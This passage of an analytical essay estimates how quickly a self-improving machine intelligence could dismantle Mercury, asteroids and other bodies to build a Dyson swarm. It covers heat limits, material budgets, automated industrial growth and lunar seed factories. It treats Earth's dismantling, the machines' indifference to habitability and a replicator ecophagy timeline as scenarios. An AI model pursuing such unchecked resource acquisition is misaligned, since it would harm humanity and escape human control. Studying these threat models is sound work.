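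The receivers and launchers would still heat the ground. The "sky scoop" that thequantummilkman describes would avoid most of this heat as well. Machines on the surface would toss rock only a few hundred metres up, and a heavy, cup-shaped satellite would sweep past and catch it. The satellite's motion would supply the energy to lift the rock, and other spacecraft would restore that motion far from the planet. About half the energy would become heat, but it would heat the scoop rather than the ground.

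thequantummilkman leaves open how heavy a scoop must be to survive. Each kilogram it catches at escape speed releases about 9 megajoules, enough to melt the rock and boil some of it. Spread evenly through a scoop a hundred times as heavy as its load, this would raise the temperature by only about 180 degrees. If each scoop needed a day to cool, regain its speed and return, finishing Mercury in 31 years would require scoops with a total mass of nearly 1% of the planet's.

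## Which bodies would be used first, and how much matter is needed

Heat is a serious obstacle only if the machines have to remove a large part of Mercury. How much they have to remove depends mainly on how thin they can make their collectors.

The mass of a full Dyson swarm is its area multiplied by its areal density (mass per square metre). A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has 15% of the area of one at the Earth's distance, so it needs 15% of the material at the same thickness. The masses below are for finished collectors and exclude waste rock and manufacturing machinery.

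| Mass per square metre | Full swarm at Mercury's distance | Full swarm at the Earth's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 grams | 3.3 × 10^19 kg (1.4% of the asteroid belt) | 2.2 × 10^20 kg (9% of the asteroid belt) |
| 10 grams | 4.2 × 10^20 kg (18% of the asteroid belt) | 2.8 × 10^21 kg (1.2 asteroid belts) |
| 1 kilogram | 4.2 × 10^22 kg (13% of Mercury) | 2.8 × 10^23 kg (85% of Mercury) |
| 3.92 kilograms | 1.6 × 10^23 kg (half of Mercury) | 1.1 × 10^24 kg (3.3 Mercurys) |
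| 42 kilograms | 1.8 × 10^24 kg (30% of the Earth) | 1.2 × 10^25 kg (all the rocky planets, the Moon and the asteroids) |

The larger figures describe how much matter is available, not how much a collector needs. Sandberg gets 42 kilograms per square metre by spreading the whole inner solar system over a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Adding the usable part of the outer planets raises this to about 600 kilograms, equivalent to a layer of iron eight centimetres thick. thequantummilkman notes that Armstrong and Sandberg also seem to have worked backwards from the mass of Mercury to get their figure of 3.92 kilograms.

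In 2002 Leitl thought that using all the Sun's output might take more than Mercury's mass. That would be true for collectors at the Earth's distance weighing one kilogram per square metre, if more than 15% of the planet were unusable. Collectors at Mercury's distance, or much thinner ones, would need far less than Mercury's mass.

### Collectors that float on sunlight

At Drexler's figure of 0.78 grams, the push of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity. At a distance r from the Sun, the push on a square metre that absorbs all the light is L ÷ (4πr²c), where L is the solar luminosity and c is the speed of light. The Sun's gravity pulls the same square metre inwards with a force of GMm ÷ r², where M is the Sun's mass and m is the areal density. Setting the two equal makes r² cancel:

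m = L ÷ (4πcGM) ≈ 0.78 grams per square metre

A collector too heavy for sunlight to hold up has to orbit to avoid falling into the Sun, and one that is too light blows away unless something holds it down. Sandberg writes that the calculation of this balance assumes a perfect mirror, but the formula is for a surface that absorbs light. Sunlight pushes twice as hard on a perfect mirror facing the Sun, so the mirror could weigh about 1.5 grams per square metre and still hover.

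Nobody has built a solar collector this light. A sheet of silicon weighing 0.78 grams per square metre would be a third of a micrometre thick, with no mass left for wiring or a transmitter. The membrane of IKAROS, a Japanese solar sail flown in 2010, was 7.5 micrometres thick and weighed about ten grams per square metre.

Mirrors can be thinner than solar cells. In 1999 Leitl noted that a metal foil a tenth of a micrometre thick would reflect about 95% of the light. An aluminium foil that thin would weigh about 0.27 grams per square metre. A swarm could consist mostly of foil that concentrates light on a few compact power plants, but the plants would need radiators to shed their waste heat. If 70% of the energy became waste heat, and the radiators ran at 1,000 K, weighed one kilogram per square metre and radiated from both faces, the radiators for the whole swarm would weigh about as much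 as the asteroid belt.

Even so, thin collectors greatly reduce the need to dismantle planets. One of the two men who proposed the 2013 Mercury plan later preferred hovering foils because they would require only the largest asteroids and leave Mercury intact. If the machines did use Mercury, a swarm at its distance from the Sun, with a mass of 0.78 grams per square metre, would take a layer of rock about 150 metres deep. With its surface at 2,000 K and half the launch energy wasted as heat, Mercury could radiate away the heat from refining and launching that layer in about three and a half months.

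Human industry is still far from even this scale. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*, which restates Dyson's argument, puts the material now available to humanity at about 10^17 kilograms. At 0.78 grams per square metre, that would be enough for 0.3% of a swarm at Mercury's distance.

### Computers need more matter than collectors

A swarm that only gathers power can be light, but one that uses the power for computing also has to get rid of the resulting heat. Leitl told Bradbury in 1999 that the Sun gives off so much power that finding enough material for the computers would be difficult. Bradbury disagreed. He thought Mercury or the Moon had enough mass for tiny computers to use the Sun's whole output, though he wasn't sure that either had the right elements. He saw the radiators as the real problem, and repeated the point years later on Wikipedia's *Talk:Matrioshka brain*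 page, writing that most of the mass would go into radiators and cooling fluid.

A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so cool radiators have to be enormous. The table shows the radiator mass needed to shed the Sun's whole output once, assuming the radiators emit from one side and weigh one kilogram per square metre, the figure Bradbury used.

| Radiator temperature | Mass | Comparison |
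|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 6.8 × 10^21 kg | 9% of the Moon |
| 300 K | 8.3 × 10^23 kg | 2.5 Mercurys |
| 100 K | 6.8 × 10^25 kg | 11 Earths |
| 50 K | 1.1 × 10^27 kg | more than half of Jupiter |

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, which favours colder computers. Sandberg estimates that the planets contain about 1.8 × 10^26 kilograms of usable material. Radiators at about 78 K would use all of it if they had a mass of one kilogram per square metre.

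Bradbury's design has five to ten nested layers of computers, extending from inside Mercury's orbit to beyond Pluto's, with each layer running on the heat of the one inside it. Another contributor to the discussion page objected that this is close to the worst possible use of mass, because the outer layers contain most of the matter and do little of the computing. A machine short of material would do better with one small, hot sphere. How much matter is needed therefore depends heavily on what the intelligence wants, and could range from a small part of the asteroid belt to every planet.

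### Weak gravity, strong sunlight or carbon

Dyson chose Jupiter because it has the most mass. Leitl and Bradbury gave more weight to how quickly a body could be used, but they ranked the bodies by different criteria.

Leitl judged bodies by how easy they were to lift, and argued in 1999 that asteroids were "fundamentally much easier" than planets. Their only drawback was that most lie beyond Mars, which he thought would cause only some delay if the machines had to start from a microscopic seed. An older plan in *Space Solar Power Review Vol 12 Num 3&4* also puts asteroids first. In this plan, factories on one asteroid send more factories and engines to others, and the process repeats until it has exhausted the solar system's resources.

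In 1999, Bradbury judged bodies by how much sunlight they receive. He told Leitl that his method would also work on asteroids, but would take longer there because sunlight is weaker at their distance. In April 2000 he said that "Mercury has got to go", and added that moving collectors from Mercury into a power grid around the Sun takes little extra speed.

Energy payback time combines both criteria in one number. The next table assumes collectors that weigh one kilogram per square metre and turn 30% of the sunlight at the body's distance from the Sun into useful work. It also assumes that each kilogram takes 9 megajoules to refine, plus the average energy needed to lift it off the body. The last column shows how many full swarms at Earth's distance the body could supply if all of its matter were usable.

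| Body | Energy payback time | Number of swarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.5 hours | 1.2 |
| Moon | 7 hours | 0.26 |
| Venus | 15 hours | 17 |
| Mars | 26 hours | 2.3 |
| Earth | 32 hours | 21 |
| Asteroid belt | 44 hours | 0.009 |
| Titan | 4 weeks | 0.5 |
| Triton | 8 months | 0.08 |

Mercury is by far the best body to use first, and asteroids are worse than even the Earth. Refining takes the same energy per kilogram everywhere, so the energy saved by an asteroid's weak gravity doesn't make up for sunlight nearly 50 times weaker than Mercury's. thequantummilkman suggests that an asteroid with a hundredth of Mercury's radius would be better than Mercury, but leaves out the energy needed for refining. When that is included, even the smallest asteroid would be worse than Mercury unless refining took less than about 0.12 megajoules per kilogram, which is under a twentieth of the energy needed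 to melt silicon.

Leitl's criterion works better once machines no longer depend on local sunlight. If they already have a large power supply, they can beam energy to the asteroids, where a kilogram of refined material takes about 40% less energy to produce than on Mercury. Small bodies also cool faster, and the asteroid belt has enough mass for a full swarm if the collectors are thin. They could weigh up to 8.5 grams per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun, or 57 grams at Mercury's.

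Combining the two men's preferences therefore makes more sense than following either alone. Machines could multiply on Mercury until the planet became too hot, then use the power they had gained to mine asteroids. thequantummilkman proposes this order, and Bradbury suggested much the same to Leitl in 1999.

Bradbury's 1999 schedule follows the same logic, with each stage providing the power for the next. Mercury is used first, then everything else except Saturn and Jupiter, and finally those two planets.

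Bradbury's 2002 list ranks bodies as material for computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, which he expected to need a lot of carbon. The list seems to reverse the order above, with Titan and Triton near the top, then Uranus and everything beyond it, and iron-rich cores last. In 2000 he had written that power collection would require little more than Mercury but that computronium was "another situation". So Mercury could still be used first for power and Titan for computers.

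Carbon is a good reason to go to the outer solar system only if the machines need a great deal of it. Bradbury suggested taking carbon from the carbon dioxide in Venus's atmosphere, which contains about 1.3 × 10^20 kilograms of carbon. That is enough for nearly four swarms of carbon collectors at Mercury's distance, at 0.78 grams per square metre. Room-temperature carbon radiators would need far more carbon. At one kilogram per square metre, they would weigh six times as much as Titan. Titan's gravity is weak, but material exported from it must also escape Saturn. That takes another 16 megajoules per kilogram from Titan's orbit, nearly three times the energy needed to lift a kilogram off Mercury.

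### When one element runs short

A body can have plenty of mass and still lack something the machines need. If an element makes up a fraction f of the body and a fraction g of each machine, the body can supply that element for at most f/g of its own mass in machines. The element with the lowest ratio sets the limit:

largest mass of machines = mass of the body × lowest value of (f ÷ g)

Suppose a machine is 1% copper, and copper makes up ten parts per million of the rock. The machines must then process 1,000 kilograms of rock for each kilogram they build. If processing takes 9 megajoules per kilogram of rock, a collector on Mercury would need 38 days, rather than an hour and a half, to gather the energy used to build it. Growing from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm would take about four years instead of a little over two days, not counting delays from travel or heat.

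The energy needed could be much lower. The thermodynamic minimum for separating a kilogram of copper from rock that dilute is only about half a megajoule, and almost all of the 9,000 megajoules in the example goes into processing rock that the machines then throw away. Richer ores, better separation and substitutes would all save energy. Bradbury expected substitutes to solve most shortages. He had learned from Freitas that machines built atom by atom might need only 10 to 15 elements, and he acknowledged that one of these might be scarce on Mercury.

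Importing the missing element is practical only for a light swarm. If the element makes up one per cent of the swarm's mass, a swarm of one kilogram per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need 2.8 × 10^21 kilograms of it, more than the mass of the asteroid belt. A swarm of 0.78 grams per square metre at Mercury's distance would need less than a thousandth of the mass of Ceres.

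### Whether one design could use every planet

The blog post *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* raises a more basic objection about composition. It grants that someone could build a microscopic replicator, but argues that such machines could not convert planets by themselves, because any machine needs certain elements in fairly fixed proportions. Rocky planets consist mostly of iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, while the outer layers of icy moons are mostly hydrogen, oxygen, carbon and nitrogen. Only oxygen is on both lists. Replicators could refine a planet's trace elements, but these would supply only enough material to convert a tiny fraction of the planet.

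Sending a different design to each planet would still leave the problem of local differences in composition. A replicator that matched the average composition of Mars might land on a plain of nearly pure silica, and another of the same design might land on polar ice. They would have to exchange materials over long distances, which would be more efficient with roads, vehicles and central factories. At that point, according to the post, there would be little reason to make the replicators nanoscale. Turning one element into another would avoid the exchange, but today it takes particle accelerators and a huge amount of energy.

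One reader replied that a replicator could carry instructions for many environments, because the data would take little space. The author answered that instructions don't provide a workable design, and that nobody knows how to build complex molecules mostly from silicon and oxygen. Another reader noted that these two elements make up only about three quarters of the Earth's crust and less than half of the whole planet, leaving many others to work with. The same reader expected small replicators to start the process and then build large machines, which would do most of the digging and would not need to copy themselves, and the author largely agreed.

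The objection is therefore convincing against identical dust-sized machines that consume whatever they land on, but much weaker against an industry with many kinds of machines. Rock contains silicon for solar cells, aluminium for mirrors and wires, and iron for frames. Such an industry would have to move materials around each planet, which would add to the delay before new machines start work.

The post also concludes that a Dyson swarm would take at least several centuries and more likely many millennia. This estimate rests mainly on the sunlight that falls on a planet's surface, not on the planet's composition. At the post's figure of 10 megajoules per kilogram, the sunlight on Mercury would take over half a million years to break down all the planet's rock. But a 0.78-gram swarm needs only the top 150 metres, which the same sunlight could refine in about 60 years, or refine and launch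 in about 120, even if the finished collectors never sent any power back.

### Giant planets, comets and the Sun

Sandberg estimates that Uranus and Neptune contain about 94 × 10^24 kilograms of usable material, compared with 75 × 10^24 for Jupiter and Saturn. Taking them apart would also require far less energy per usable kilogram, with Uranus needing less than a hundredth as much as Jupiter. This supports Bradbury's high ranking of Uranus as a source of material for computers. Machines that far from the Sun would still need beamed power or fusion, and Leitl saw the giant planets' hydrogen mainly as fuel.

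Leitl also mentioned hydrogen in the Oort Cloud, a distant shell of comets around the solar system. Centauri Dreams reports an estimate that these comets total several Earth masses, uncertain by about a factor of ten. Their gravity is so weak that they satisfy Leitl's criterion better than anything else. But from 10,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a minimum-energy trip to the inner solar system takes about 180,000 years. Machines could use comets where they are, or use more energy to move them faster, but comets can't supply an expansion that takes decades.

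The Sun is the largest source of matter. Feynman (1997), in *Set the controls for the heart of the Sun*, complained that a civilisation could turn every planet into a Dyson sphere and still leave 99.9% of the solar system's mass unused. About 1.3% of the Sun is heavier than helium, which is some 4,500 Earth masses, or roughly 150 times the usable material in all the planets.

Carl Feynman wanted to take the Sun apart to release its energy faster. Bradbury's machines would instead lift gas out, keep the heavier elements and return the hydrogen and helium, which he expected to slow the Sun's fusion and make it last longer. A smaller, cooler Sun would also let the computers move closer together. Both plans would be very slow if they relied on sunlight, because the Sun's binding energy is about 6.9 × 10^41 joules, as much as it radiates in 57 million years.

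### The Earth's place in the order

Earth would be used late by most of these criteria. It has the deepest gravity well of the rocky planets, its energy payback time is about 20 times Mercury's, and nearly a third of it is an iron-rich core. Bradbury thought iron would eventually be useful as a coolant for the hottest computers or for magnetic storage in the coldest, but that other material would be used first.

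Being late in the order doesn't guarantee the Earth much time. On Bradbury's 1999 schedule, the machines would dismantle it within about 12 years of capturing the Sun's output. The order alone would give humanity centuries only if the machines finished dismantling Saturn and Jupiter first. Corbin argues that an expanding intelligence would not overlook the last 1% of the Earth, which is somewhat persuasive because that 1% has 25 times the mass of the whole asteroid belt.

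Earth's surface may be at more risk than its interior. Carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen are scarce in the Earth as a whole but relatively abundant near the surface, where people and factories already are. Machines that needed those elements early might take them without mining the mantle or core.

Greg Burch, a list member, asked Bradbury in 2000 whether he could use other matter and spare Mercury and Venus for a while. Bradbury accepted nostalgia as a reason but asked for a "rational" argument for leaving useful matter at the bottom of a gravity well. He also worried that sparing one planet would lead to demands to spare others. One answer, for a swarm that only collects power, is that it would not need the Earth's matter.

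But leaving the Earth intact would not be enough to keep it habitable. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block the Earth's sunlight unless the collectors turned edge-on as they passed between the Earth and the Sun. The gap would be about 860,000 kilometres wide and would let through only about one part in 70,000 of the Sun's light. The swarm would also have to release nearly all the energy it caught as infrared heat. If it radiated this heat evenly in every direction, the Earth would receive about as much power from the swarm as it now gets from the Sun. With the sunlight through the gap, the Earth's energy supply would roughly double and the planet would become far too hot for people, so the machines would also have to shade it or send their waste heat elsewhere.

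## From industry on Earth to the first self-sustaining industry in space

Factories on Earth would have to make Sandberg's few hundred square metres of collectors and the square kilometre of panels that he and Armstrong assumed on Mercury. Almost all of those factories need human workers, and none can copy itself. To expand through the solar system, a self-improving intelligence would first have to automate this industry, enlarge it, and land enough equipment elsewhere for growth to continue without supplies from Earth.

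### An economy of machines that build machines

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast automated industry could grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) treats the economy as a collection of machines that reproduce one another. It combines the US accounts behind the one-year doubling estimate, which cover about 400 industries, with figures on how much equipment each industry has and how quickly that equipment wears out.

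A made-up economy with only two industries shows how the method works. Suppose that each tonne of steel mill makes ten tonnes of steel a year, and that each tonne of machine tools turns two tonnes of steel a year into new mills and tools. Five tonnes of tools then use all the steel that one tonne of mill makes. These six tonnes of machinery produce ten tonnes of new machinery a year, so the economy grows at a rate of 10/6, or 1.67 a year, and doubles every five months. Doubling the productivity of the mills would raise the rate only to 1.82, but doubling the productivity of the tools would raise it to 2.86.

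Binder does the same calculation for every industry at once. Let x be the list of all their outputs, A the inputs that each unit of output uses up, D the equipment that wears out in making it, and K the equipment that a unit of yearly output requires. If every industry grows at the rate g and reinvests everything, then:

x = (A + D + gK) x

The maximum growth rate is the only value of g at which every industry can have a positive output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

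| What Binder assumes | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers do all the work, and factories run around the clock | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| The same, with costlier mining and fuel, and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| No offices or other equipment that only people need, and no delays | 1.15 | 7 months |
| The same, with all energy from present-day solar power | 0.48 | 17 months |
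| The best methods used since 1947, better management and cheap, short-lived equipment | 1.7 to 1.8 | 4.5 to 5 months |

The rate of 1.15 falls to 0.88 if factories take as long to build as the fastest ones do today. Solar power slows growth further because a present-day solar power industry takes, by Binder's estimate, 1.6 years to generate as much energy as went into it. Oil would allow faster growth, but building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil.

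The last row includes old methods because a factory of 1947 used more labour and less machinery for each tonne it produced. If robots make labour cheap, the older factory can pay for its own replacement sooner. Binder's central estimate of the growth rate for existing and historical methods is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. One reader had made a rougher calculation for a machine shop that copies itself and got five weeks, mainly by making everything in it five times smaller. Small replicators also copy themselves faster in Merkle and Freitas's survey, although their rule would predict that this reduction in size speeds up copying 3.3 times rather than five.

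An economy can grow at these rates only once it has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output today, but it would have to make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Binder finds that, starting from the present mix, energy production would first double about four years after full automation and double again a little over two years later.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, since the growth rates all rest on the assumption that machines can do the physical work. Binder later examined this assumption and found that about a third of the labour in the relevant industries needs movement and manual skill. Half of that third is factory work, which he thinks existing robot arms could mostly do if a capable AI controlled them. Repairs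 look harder, because breakdowns are unpredictable and often happen in cramped places.

On Earth, people could do whatever the machines could not. AI Frontiers points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. A factory on the Moon would have no such workers, so machines that could do nearly everything except repairs might transform industry on Earth but be unable to keep a lunar factory running.

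### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Binder also asked how fast an energy supply could multiply if engineers designed it for rapid copying instead of long service. His solar panel is a plastic film that rolls out over the ground, weighs 100 grams per square metre and lasts a year. Making a square metre takes about 4 megajoules, and it delivers about 40 watts averaged over day and night. Counting only the film, the panel takes 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it, compared with 37 hours for Sandberg's collector in space.

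Making the film takes only a sixth of the energy needed to make the complete system. The rest goes into wiring, converters, batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, which raise the payback time to about ten days. Using the power where the panels produce it would cut this to just over four days. After adding the energy needed to build the factories, the time they take to start working and the delays in moving materials between them, Binder puts the shortest doubling time for the power supply at between ten days and a month.

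This is a limit for energy production alone. Binder expects that mining and smelting could keep up, but he leaves open whether the makers of vehicles, robots and computer chips could, because their supply chains are much longer. With present methods, oil and gas extraction has the tightest limit of its own among the industries he lists, at 9 a year, yet the economy as a whole can reach only 1.15, because each industry also has to supply the others. The same ratio would turn a doubling time of 16 days into about four months. The comparison is crude, since Binder's figure already includes the energy in the factories. Even so, a few weeks is better read as a minimum doubling time than as a forecast.

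### How large industry on Earth could grow

Covering all of Earth's land with Binder's film would supply about 6 × 10^15 watts, 300 times what humanity uses now. Power use would reach that level after about eight doublings.

Some elements would run short much earlier. Binder's design would exhaust the known reserves of caesium and iodine at about 60 to 70 trillion watts, which is less than two doublings away. Seawater contains more iodine, and other panel designs should be able to do without caesium. Binder's figures suggest that copper would become a constraint once panels had covered little more than a quarter of the land, although he writes that this would happen only after they had covered most of it. The system needs about 880 million tonnes of copper for every 10^15 watts, and his table lists resources of 1,500 million tonnes. Builders could use aluminium instead for much of the wiring,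 or use more energy to extract copper from poorer rock, so a shortage would probably slow growth without stopping it.

Heat is a firmer limit, because nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes the climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who warned in 1969 that, at the growth rates of that time, the heat from human activity would take less than 200 years to rival the energy arriving from the Sun.

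Life on Earth would be in danger long before that. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, put the ceiling on power use at about 10^15 watts, half of what climatologists had speculated might melt the polar ice caps. This ceiling is 50 times humanity's present power use, enough to give ten billion people 100 kilowatts each. Spread over the whole planet, it would be 2 watts per square metre, roughly half the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. By the usual estimates, that would eventually warm the Earth by about 1.5°C.

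The Extropians discussed this ceiling in August 1999. Bradbury reported that Freitas had answered his questions with a range of 100 to 1,000 kilowatts per person, and said this agreed with his own figure of 400. The list member who replied to Bradbury had suggested 10,000 kilowatts, considering only how much energy was available. At that rate, the six billion people then alive would have used a third of all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

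Solar panels on the ground add less heat than other power sources, because much of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only if they are darker than whatever they cover. Suppose sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, the bare ground reflects 20% of it, and the panels reflect 10% and turn 20% into electricity. Each square metre of panel then delivers 40 watts of electricity and adds 20 watts of heat. On these assumptions, panels on a third of the land could supply industry with 2 × 10^15 watts before it reached Freitas's ceiling. All the heat from nuclear reactors or from power beamed from space would count towards that ceiling.

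Today's power use would have to double between five and six times to reach 10^15 watts. If the first two doublings took as long as Binder estimates and the rest took 14 months each, industry would reach that ceiling about 11 years after full automation. Freitas concluded that in the long run only progress in space could get around this limit. He ruled out giant sunshades because any that helped much would devastate photosynthesis.

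Machines that did not care about photosynthesis could ignore his ceiling, and Freitas also considered what would happen then. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, asked how fast microscopic replicators could convert all living matter into copies of themselves. He put the mass of the biosphere at 5 × 10^15 kilograms and the heat from converting it at 100 megajoules per kilogram, which makes 5 × 10^23 joules in total. In his simple model, an Earth four degrees warmer radiates about 10^16 watts more than it does now. The shortest time for the conversion is therefore:

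5 × 10^23 joules ÷ 10^16 watts = 5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 20 months

Replicators that let the Earth warm to the boiling point of water could finish in about two weeks. More efficient replicators could finish sooner while keeping the warming to four degrees. Drexler suggested that molecular manufacturing could in theory waste as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would reduce the 20 months to 14 hours, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. The model leaves out greenhouse gases, which would make the limit stricter, and the oceans, which could absorb a lot of heat in the short run.

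Freitas wanted to show that the heat from fast replicators would reveal them in time for people to respond. Peter McCluskey replied that replicators could cut up most of the biomass first and digest it later, so they could do nearly all of the damage before producing most of the heat. His objection weakens the argument that people would have time to respond, but the heat limit still applies to an industry, which has to process the material to use it.

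The heat limit for the Earth depends on whether the intelligence wants to keep the planet habitable. If it does, it has to move most of its growth elsewhere after five or six doublings. Otherwise, it can keep growing on Earth for several more.

### A hundred-tonne factory on the Moon

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, contains the best-known plan for starting an industry in space. The plan begins with a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon and uses local soil to build more of itself.

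In Freitas and Zachary's (1981) design for the seed, five robots pave the site by melting the soil into slabs of basalt with focused sunlight. Other robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring the soil to a chemical plant, which extracts the elements. Workshops make these into parts, and assembly robots build machines from the parts. The factory is circular to keep distances inside it short, and it grows outwards over ground that the robots have already mined and refilled with slag.

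The study gave the 100-tonne seed one year to reproduce itself, which would require making about 270 kilograms of machinery a day. If the factory used all its output to grow, it would double in mass every year and weigh about 100,000 tonnes after ten years. One year is ambitious, since Merkle and Freitas's rule suggests 5.6 years for a replicator of this mass.

The seed's ability to copy itself depends on closure, the share of its own parts that a replicating factory can make without imports. The study argued that complete closure was plausible. Proving it would require listing every part in the seed, down to the screws and springs, and showing that the factory could make all of them in the right numbers within the year. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that the factory must make the tools that make the parts, and must be nearly self-sufficient in energy and information.

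### Starting smaller and cruder

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first published in 2013) proposes a way to avoid launching such a large seed. The first machines would be too few and too simple to copy themselves. They would make a second generation that is cruder but can process more material, and each generation after that would be more advanced. The paper compares this to giving the robots machines from the 1700s and having them work up to modern ones, with engineers on Earth supplying the knowledge.

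Closure rises over successive generations. At the start, everything comes from Earth. The second generation imports its electronics as finished units, and the third builds its own circuit boards but still imports the chips. The fourth builds the lithography machines that print chips, and by the sixth the lunar industry makes everything it needs. The model has seven stages, counting one intermediate step, and spans about 20 years, or roughly three years per stage.

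| | NASA study | Metzger and colleagues, least launched | Metzger and colleagues, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass sent to the Moon | 100 tonnes | 12 tonnes | 41 tonnes |
| Closure | complete from the start, as an aim | rises to complete | rises to complete |
| Time | 1 year for each copy | about 20 years to full closure | about 20 years to full closure |
| Output | 100 tonnes of machinery in the first year | 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots by the end | up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots by the end |

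Sending about three and a half times as much mass therefore produces an industry about 250 times as large. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a design for an even smaller seed of five to ten tonnes, consisting of two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. The machines would then build a factory covering about a square kilometre, guided remotely by people on Earth until it was finished.

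Metzger and colleagues called their assessment very rough. They left out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the robots from Earth. They also assumed that within a couple of decades robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. This looks like their weakest assumption. A machine that prints today's most advanced chips weighs about 180 tonnes, more than NASA's seed, and its parts come from hundreds of specialised suppliers. A lunar industry could use older, simpler chips, but its robots would then have to run on them.

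### The last few parts

Importing the difficult parts seems an easy way out, since chips weigh very little. It works for a small industry but not for one that keeps doubling. If closure is c, the imported share of each new machine is 1 − c, so the mass of machinery that the industry can build in a year is at most:

new machinery = imports ÷ (1 − c)

The industry can grow exponentially as long as imports can grow with demand, but once imports reach a maximum, output does too. The table assumes that Earth sends 1,000 tonnes a year.

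| Closure | New machinery per year |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 100,000 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 1 million tonnes |
| 99.99% | 10 million tonnes |

Even the lightest swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would weigh 3.3 × 10^16 tonnes. At the rate in the last row, making that much machinery would take more than three billion years. Metzger and colleagues reached the same conclusion on a smaller scale. They found that within a few decades even the chips would be too expensive to launch.

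A self-improving intelligence could send much more than 1,000 tonnes if it first enlarged industry on Earth. At Freitas's ceiling of 10^15 watts, launches that used 1% of the power at 10% efficiency would lift about 500 million tonnes a year out of the Earth's gravity. Even if the industry in space imported only 0.01% of its mass (99.99% closure), imports on that scale would take more than 6,000 years to support growth to the mass of the lightest swarm. An industry meant to enclose the Sun therefore has to make practically everything itself, including its chips.

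A larger industry on Earth would help more at the beginning than later. Metzger and colleagues kept their seed small because launches are expensive, and accepted 20 years of slow improvement as a result. An intelligence that could launch millions of tonnes could send finished chip factories and skip most of that process. The extra mass itself would help less. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would need 48 years to reach the mass of the lightest swarm, and a million-tonne seed would need 35.

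### Starting from Mars

In the 2021 simulation of a Dyson swarm, the builders start from Mars and take about 45 years to send the Earth tens of trillions of watts. By Binder's figures, automated industry on Earth could double its energy production twice, to around 80 trillion watts, in less than seven years. A swarm built from Mars would therefore be a slow way to meet the Earth's own energy needs, and it makes more sense as a way to grow beyond the heat limit.

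The Moon also looks like a better place to start. It gets more than twice as much sunlight per square metre as Mars, and lifting a kilogram off it takes less than a quarter of the energy. Supplies from Earth arrive in days instead of months, and operators on Earth can control robots there with a delay of under three seconds, which matters while the machines still need help. Mars has plenty of carbon and nitrogen in its atmosphere, but Metzger and colleagues note that the Moon's polar ice contains both.

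### Space industry in 2026

Present plans for the Moon are a long way from any of these designs. LunA-10, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, has studied how a lunar economy could develop over about ten years. Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon* reports that the LunA-10 field guide divides this development into four ages. One of these, the "Exploration Age" from 2025 to 2030, consists of one-off missions with government backing, with infrastructure confined to individual landers. The longer-term aim is for NASA and companies to buy power and data on the Moon as services. These services would be useful to a replicating factory, but providing them is a much smaller task than building one.

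Lunar industry has not yet reached the first generation on Metzger and colleagues' scale, in which imported machines make oxygen, water, crude metals and solar cells from local material. When they wrote, NASA had built only basic equipment for making oxygen and had field-tested it on a volcano in Hawaii. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting*, Ellery describes self-replication as still under development and hopes that 3D printing of motors and electronics will lead to a factory that can copy itself.

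Companies are taking more interest in orbital data centres. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud put a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's data-centre processors into orbit, and Google announced that it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Such projects could make launches cheaper and help engineers learn to cool large computers in space. But every chip, panel and radiator in these data centres comes from Earth, so their closure is zero, and launching more of them would add computing power without helping space industry build its own.

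## Whether new technologies would hold growth up, and for how long

Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock. An expanding machine intelligence would have to develop one, along with any other new technology its plans required. A technological bottleneck is a capability that growth needs but that the machines cannot acquire immediately.

New technologies can delay growth for three reasons. First, a design may be unfinished. NASA's 1980 study, for example, lacked the complete parts list it needed to prove that its lunar factory could copy itself. More intelligence helps most with unfinished designs, because the missing work is largely thinking. Second, a design may need long physical tests. A week in a laboratory may not show how a collector that has to survive ten years close to the Sun would fail. Better theory can reduce the number of tests, but each remaining test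 still takes time. Third, a technology may need more power than the machines have. Leitl called these "high-threshold technologies". To use one, the machines must either grow until they have enough power or find a design that needs less.

A missing technology does not always hold growth up. Suppose that existing methods let the machines double their power supply every year, which would take them from humanity's present supply to the Sun's whole output in 44 years. If after 20 years they develop a replicator with a doubling time of one week, the last 24 doublings take less than six months, and the whole expansion takes about 20 and a half years instead of 44. Lacking a better technology therefore delays the expansion by at most the time that the worse one would take. Growth stops only where no available technology can do the job, as with the computer chips that a space industry cannot yet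 make for itself.

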